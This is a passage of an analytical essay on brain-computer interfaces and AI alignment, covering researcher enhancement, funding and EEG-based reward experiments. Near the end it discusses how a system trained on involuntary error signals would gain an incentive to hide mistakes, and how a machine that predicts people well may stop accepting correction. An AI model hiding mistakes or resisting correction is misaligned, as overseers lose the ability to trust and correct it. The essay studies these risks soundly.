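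These results show that an implant can stay accurate for years and that a patient can run it without engineers in the room. They are weak evidence about whether implants could enhance healthy people. The speech implants record from the part of the brain that controls the mouth and face while the patient tries to talk. In a healthy person, the same commands reach working muscles and produce speech at 160 words a minute. The patients gain so much because the implants make up for speech they had lost. None of these speeds measures memory, reasoning or judgement. Jiang expects large early gains where a BCI bypasses damaged pathways, and diminishing gains after that.

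Reading more of the brain also creates work for the user. A word active in someone's language areas may be one of several candidates, or one they have decided not to say. Jiang argues that such a signal becomes communication only when the person selects and confirms it, and confirming takes time. The headband in Bashkansky's scenario avoids this delay only because it skips the confirmation.

A proper test of enhancement would have healthy people do the same task with and without a BCI. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* comes close to this with a device that needs no surgery. Participants reached about 5 to 6 bits per second with a mouse and less than 0.5 with the BCI. An implant would do better, but testing one this way would mean operating on people who have no medical need for it.

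Neuralink's current trials are for people with medical conditions, not for making people faster or smarter. Silverman reported in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the company announced in November 2026 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, the late-stage kind that can support an application to sell a device. People with ALS may be eligible. The announcement did not give the trial's size or length. More than 30 people had taken part in Neuralink's research by then, and the implant remains experimental. The other studies on Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page are for people with paralysis, severe speech impairment or severe loss of vision.

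### Who else gets faster

If enhancement did work on healthy people, AI companies would want it as much as safety researchers would. Suppose dangerous AI is 60 months of capabilities research away, and BCIs double the speed of every researcher. Dangerous AI would then arrive in 30 months, and alignment researchers would do 60 months' worth of work in that time. They would be as well prepared as before, but legislators and diplomats without BCIs would have half as much time to prepare.

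But the two kinds of research may not speed up equally. As AI systems take over more of the work, human speed has less effect on the pace of research. Suppose people account for 20% of the time in capabilities research and 80% in alignment research, because alignment depends more on human judgement. Doubling human speed would then shorten the time until dangerous AI only from 60 months to 54, and alignment researchers would do 90 months' worth of work at the old pace in that time. These percentages are invented, and reversing them would reverse the result. niplav's objection depends on how much faster people would speed up each field, and nobody in this debate has compared the two.

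niplav sees two ways out. One is to restrict access: a company that cares about alignment could gain a strong lead in BCIs and supply them only to organisations working on alignment. niplav's example is Neuralink, but Musk has since founded an AI developer, xAI, so his incentives point both ways. Secrecy would also be hard to keep. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* warns that other companies may develop the same technology in parallel, and that investors who pay for it will want to use it.

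The other possibility is that BCIs could make people wiser. niplav observes that capabilities researchers are already very intelligent, and that if AI is as dangerous as alignment researchers fear, they are doing something they would reject on reflection. More intelligence alone might only make them better at it. But niplav also considers that wisdom may not be a separate trait, and that people may come to accept the arguments about AI risk largely because they happen to encounter them. In that case, people who could take in more arguments more quickly would be more likely to change course. Both accounts leave out competition. Researchers can accept that AI is dangerous and still build it because they believe a less careful rival otherwise will, and a BCI wouldn't change that reasoning.

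niplav's verdicts seem to conflict here. The passage on capabilities research judges that widespread BCIs which raise only intelligence would be "net-zero in expectation", while the conclusion treats BCI research as "net-positive". The two are compatible if the benefit comes from somewhere other than general enhancement, such as restricted access, better neuroscience, or brain data for training AI systems. But then enhancement, the use that most people have in mind, contributes nothing to niplav's favourable estimate.

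### Whether the money would do more elsewhere

niplav thinks BCIs, even if useful, are arguably a worse use of scarce money than more work on interpretability. niplav compares interpretability to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people. Donors use GiveDirectly as a benchmark because a new cause should at least do more good than handing out the money. Likewise, a new approach to alignment should do more good than further work on interpretability.

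A proposal posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2022 offers a partial answer. It argues for "differential neurotechnology development", which means building the most beneficial or risk-reducing brain technologies first. Such work takes little talent away from interpretability because it draws on neurobiologists and medical device engineers, few of whom would otherwise work on AI safety. The proposal estimates that about $4 billion a year already went into non-drug brain technology, with almost none of the effort aimed at getting the safer kinds first. Spending a small sum to steer that work might therefore have a large effect.

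This weakens the objection about talent, but time remains a problem. According to the proposal, the history of devices such as cochlear implants shows that it usually takes around 30 years to get from a first demonstration in people to wide adoption. The proposal also suggests that, with a concerted effort, technologies then in development might meaningfully benefit AI safety in 10 to 20 years, or between 2032 and 2042. With *T* = 6, AI capability doubles 20 times in 10 years.

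The 16 researchers at the January 2023 workshop had the same worry. They sorted their ideas into six groups, including human enhancement, whole brain emulation and the use of BCIs to produce a reward signal, and ranked them. The approaches they expected to help alignment most were also the ones they thought least feasible and slowest to develop. They thought "cyborgism", which interleaves human and AI thinking and is closest to what Musk has in mind, would be difficult and would not help much even if it succeeded. The rankings are informed guesses from a two-hour meeting. Participants chose which question to work on, and nobody chose cost, so the organisers quickly filled in that ranking themselves.

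AE Studio, a software consultancy, invested its profits in BCI research in the hope that enhanced people would be better at solving problems such as alignment. In December 2023 it announced that it now expected advanced AI to arrive too soon for that plan to work, and that it would expand its direct work on alignment.

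## Experiments that train AI systems on brain signals

In *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment*, Long argues that devices that only read the brain could help with alignment, drawing largely on conversations with the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. AI systems have to learn how people think and what they value, most of which people never type. Brain recordings would supply more data from each person. The data might also be better, because a model that learns how people arrive at a sentence may come to reason as they do, instead of using alien concepts that produce the same sentence.

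### What brain data could add

Brain data could extend several existing training methods. One of them trains a model to imitate a person who can consult copies of the model. With a BCI, the model could learn to predict parts of the person's brain recording as well as their words. Alternatively, it could take the recording as input and predict only the words, though Hubinger thought this would be a little harder to set up.

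In other methods, a person approves or rejects what the AI does, for instance by judging a debate between two AI systems. A brain recording might capture more of the person's reaction than a yes or no. A commenter on Long's post imagined separate readings for approval, disgust, amusement and excitement, which nobody could report all at once. The commenter also warned that some of the brain regions involved are too deep to read easily. Researchers would also have to work out which pattern of brain activity goes with which feeling. Long leaves open whether this would work better than asking people for a score from one to ten.

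The most frequently mentioned use is value learning, or working out what someone wants from evidence about them. Behavior alone is ambiguous, since a colleague who stays late every evening may love the work, fear the boss or dread going home. Brain data might rule out some of these explanations. Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar argument for large general-purpose models. Because brain scans are expensive, he would use them only for two steps in training, supplying the reward and guiding the model's step-by-step reasoning. He works for a neurotechnology company, and his paper is theoretical.

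### Whether the brain holds values to read

niplav cites a 2021 paper by the neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv to support the doubt that values sit in one part of the brain. The activity of many neurons tracks how much an animal likes what it is offered, and researchers have often concluded from this that the brain gives every option a value on a common scale. Hayden and Niv argue that the brain may not do this by default. People and animals could instead learn directly which action to take in which situation, without calculating what each option is worth.

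Long's partial answer is that brain data could narrow down what a person values even if nobody can read those values directly. This works if the person has a stable set of goals that their behavior only partly reveals. If Hayden and Niv are right, there may be no such set, and a system fitted to the data would learn the person's habits, including the bad ones.

In the longer term, niplav hopes that better recordings will make whole-brain emulation possible before AI becomes too dangerous to control. Emulated people would largely share human values and could do alignment research much faster than living people. niplav would also trust an emulation more than an AI that only imitates human behavior, because the imitation is more likely to go wrong in unfamiliar situations. As with enhancement, the extra speed helps only if it advances alignment more than capabilities. The experiments below record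 far less detail than an emulation would need.

### From a brain signal to a reward

Most of the experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward. Rewards are often rare. A robot arm may get one only when it finishes the job, so for a long time it has almost nothing to learn from. A human observer could give feedback on every move, but pressing a button each time is tiring. The error-related potential, a brain signal that observers produce involuntarily when they notice a mistake, can provide this feedback without button presses.

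Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used it to train a simulated arm with seven joints to carry an object past obstacles to a goal. At each step *t*, a decoder takes a stretch of EEG and estimates the probability *p* that the observer saw the arm's last action as a mistake. The reward is then

$$r_{\text{total}}(t) = r_{\text{env}}(t) + \alpha\,(0.5 - p_t)$$

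Here *r*_env is the ordinary reward, which covers only success and collisions, and α is the weight of the brain signal. With α = 0.3, the arm's reward falls by 0.09 for an action that the decoder rates 80% likely to be a mistake, and rises by 0.09 for one that it rates 20% likely. A rating of 50% leaves the reward unchanged.

| Weight α | Success rate | Path efficiency | Mean collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
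| No brain feedback | 0.22 ± 0.38 | 0.64 ± 0.24 | 2.54 ± 9.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.43 | 0.65 ± 0.24 | 2.98 ± 9.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.43 | 0.71 ± 0.24 | 3.74 ± 15.79 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 ± 0.45 | 0.69 ± 0.24 | 2.41 ± 9.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.42 | 0.77 ± 0.25 | 3.40 ± 15.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.32 | 0.73 ± 0.27 | 1.86 ± 15.17 |

The arm succeeded 37% of the time at the best weight, compared with 22% without brain feedback. At the heavy weight of α = 0.5, it did worse than without brain feedback. Kim and colleagues suggest that this weight amplified the decoder's noise and made the arm overcautious, which would also explain why the arm had the fewest collisions at that weight.

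The spreads are very large. Since a success rate must lie between 0 and 1, an average of 0.22 with a spread of 0.38 means that most runs had a success rate near 0 and a few had one near 1. Kim and colleagues report no significance test for these differences, and three of the five weights produced more collisions than no feedback did. They got better evidence by repeating the experiment at α = 0.3 with a separate decoder for each person, five times per person. The arm learned faster than without feedback for nearly all 12 people.

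The right weight is hard to know in advance. A few months earlier, in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) had tried weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 on a similar task and found that 0.7 worked best. They used a slightly different formula, in which the brain signal could never lower the reward.

Both studies used EEG from a public dataset of 12 people who had watched a robot in an earlier experiment. The software replayed these recordings during training, so nobody was watching the arm itself. Neither paper explains how the software matched the recordings to the arm's moves. If it played an "error" recording whenever the simulator registered a mistake, the brain data was a noisy copy of information the simulator already had. The results would still show that a robot can learn from an unreliable decoder (accuracy in the earlier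 experiment was between 70% and 90% for most people), but not that it learned anything from people that the simulator couldn't have provided.

*Combining brain-computer interfaces with deep reinforcement learning for robot training* (Vukelić, Bui and colleagues, 2023) used live observers. Three people gave feedback to a simulated robot through a BCI, and three others used a keyboard. The researchers first used the recordings to train a model of each person's feedback, which then guided the robot. This is the comparison that matters in practice, but with three people in each group, it could reveal only a very large difference.

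### Predicting the reaction instead of recording it

Training with a live observer is slow because a simulated agent may need hundreds of thousands of steps. Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, avoided this by recording people first and then predicting their reactions. They recruited 32 people to drive in a virtual-reality simulator while wearing 64 electrodes, but excluded 12 from the analysis for motion sickness or lack of engagement. The car in front braked without warning every few seconds, and the researchers looked for a peak in brain activity 300 to 500 milliseconds later. This peak is a response to surprising events, not specifically to errors.

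They then trained a small neural network to predict, from the view of the road, whether this peak would be large. It was right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. While the driving agent was learning, the software subtracted the network's prediction from the agent's reward, so the agent learned to avoid scenes that would have startled a human driver.

The agent then drove in simulated towns it had not trained in and received a score out of 100 that combined distance covered and collisions avoided. When the car ahead braked suddenly, it scored 79, against 16 for ordinary reinforcement learning and 66 for an agent trained on human preferences. To provide those preferences, three people had spent about ten hours comparing 2,000 pairs of video clips. For left turns across traffic, the scores were 57, 45 and 49, in the same order. Each score is an average over five training runs,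 and the spreads are again wide (79 ± 31 against 66 ± 39 in the braking test).

This is the strongest practical result of the group, since the approach beats a standard method that uses human feedback. But the experiment doesn't compare it with a danger signal unrelated to brains. A network that learned to flag any scene in which the car ahead is close and slowing might have helped just as much. The predictor also works only for the kind of scene it was trained on.

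Other researchers are still looking for a usable signal. In *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance*, Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues (2025) had 25 people watch or steer agents in three simple tasks: a robot moving a block, a spacecraft landing, and the game Flappy Bird. A headband used near-infrared light to measure blood flow at the front of the brain. Changes in blood flow lag five to seven seconds behind events. Using these recordings, a classifier scored about 77% at distinguishing good play from bad, and about 72% at distinguishing good, poor and worst-case play.

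A fuller version of the work, *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025), reports lower averages of 67% and 46%. The classifier did about as well as guessing or worse on people whose data it had not seen, though a small sample of the new person's data improved it somewhat. No agent has yet learned from these signals. Participants called watching the spacecraft and the bird "boring", which is a problem for a method that depends on the observer's attention.

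### How much information a recording holds

Hubinger suggested estimating how much meaningful data a person produces in 30 minutes with a BCI, compared with typing alone. The following figures are illustrative, not measured.

Someone who types 40 words a minute for half an hour produces 1,200 words, or about 7,000 characters with spaces. At roughly one bit per character, that is about 7,000 bits. Now suppose the same person watches an AI system that acts every two seconds and makes a mistake half the time, while a decoder judges each action with accuracy *a*. Each judgement carries

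$$I = 1 + a\log_2 a + (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

bits. At 75% accuracy this is about 0.19 bits, and the 900 judgements in half an hour add up to about 170 bits. If only one action in ten is a mistake, the total drops to about 63.

The raw recording is much larger. In half an hour, 32 electrodes taking 256 readings a second at 16 bits each produce about 236 million bits, nearly all of them noise or activity unrelated to the AI system. Long's expectation that a person answering questions for half an hour would generate "far more data with a BCI" is correct for the raw recording, but not yet for the part that anyone can decode.

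A button pressed every two seconds would carry 900 bits, about five times as much as the decoder. The brain signal has the advantage of taking no effort, so it could be added to what the person types, though in this example it would add only about 2%. Those few bits might still be disproportionately useful, because they show which action went wrong. But Long's proposals need a much richer signal than a yes or no, and the experiments have not found one.

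### Tests with language models

Most experiments with language models have only tested whether a decoder can detect a reader's reaction. *Decoding user satisfaction during reading of pre-defined question–answer pairs* found different EEG patterns for satisfaction and dissatisfaction with answers a language model had written, but no model was trained on those patterns.

*Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* (Gherman and Zander, 2025) is the study that bears most directly on values. It used questionnaires to choose people with similar views on immigration, racism, gender equality and LGBTQ rights, so the researchers knew in advance which statements these people would accept. Thirteen participants read statements one word at a time, and the last word determined each statement's moral meaning. A decoder using their EEG could tell morally charged words from neutral ones 78% of the time and factual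 errors from correct statements 66% of the time, but it could not tell agreement from disagreement.

A system trained on this signal could detect that a statement mattered to the reader, but not whether the reader agreed with it. Finer recordings might reveal agreement or disagreement, since moral judgement also involves structures deep in the brain. But the participants had already shown whether they agreed by pressing a button after each statement.

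Signals found in one task may also fail to carry over to another. Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI*, trained decoders on EEG from two people watching a cursor jump towards or away from a target. The decoders were right 64% and 67% of the time. When the same people talked with an AI that completed sentences in expected and unexpected ways, the decoders' output fluctuated throughout and showed no clear response to the words that completed the sentences.

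*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) went further and used the brain signal to change what a model produced. Ten people looked at AI-generated images while a decoder predicted from their EEG whether they were satisfied, with about 81% accuracy. If they seemed dissatisfied, a second model rewrote the prompt and the image generator produced a new image. The share of images that satisfied the user rose from 65% to 92% with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the generator, and from 3% to 28% with the older Stable Diffusion XL.

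These figures compare the final image with the first attempt, so they don't separate the effect of the EEG from that of rewriting the prompt. As a rough calculation, if every attempt had a 65% chance of pleasing the user, and a decoder with 80% accuracy determined when to stop, about 88% of the accepted images would please them. The same calculation for Stable Diffusion XL gives only 12%, so better prompts probably explain much of the improvement there. The models' weights didn't change in either case, and the signal indicated only that something was wrong, not what. Zhang and colleagues are thinking of people who cannot type or speak, for whom even this would be useful.

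*Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (2024) describes an attempt to train language models directly on brain scans of people judging whether actions were moral. This comes close to Long's idea of value learning. But the people in the scanner also rated each action from 1 to 4, so the scans are worth their cost only if a model can learn something from them that it can't learn from the ratings.

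### Mistakes that nobody notices

Crashing a car, dropping a block and drawing the wrong number of ice cubes are mistakes that anyone can see. The AI systems that worry alignment researchers may make mistakes that supervisors miss, and an unnoticed mistake produces no error-related potential. The robot-arm formula would even reward such a mistake. If the decoder estimates a 10% chance that the observer perceived a mistake, the action earns 0.12 at α = 0.3, whether or not it was harmful. A system trained this way on work too complex for its observer would have an incentive to hide its mistakes.

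Ordinary human ratings have the same weakness, but a rater can run the code, check a source or ask a colleague before answering. An involuntary reaction comes within a second, before the person can do any of this, so brain signals are least useful for the tasks that are hardest to supervise.

Better decoding would bring back the problem from the off-switch game, where a machine that knows what a person wants has less reason to defer to them. A commenter on Long's post raised this problem for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a similar framework. The commenter wrote that it "stops being corrigible if it can accurately predict you", meaning the machine no longer lets the person correct it. The commenter wanted methods with a principled argument that more data leads to better outcomes, but did not conclude that researchers should avoid brain data.

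This danger is still remote, because a machine using a decoder that is right three times out of four has plenty left to learn from the person. Any data that predicts people well, including what they type, poses the same danger. Brain data would make it more pressing only if decoders became good enough for Long's proposals to work.
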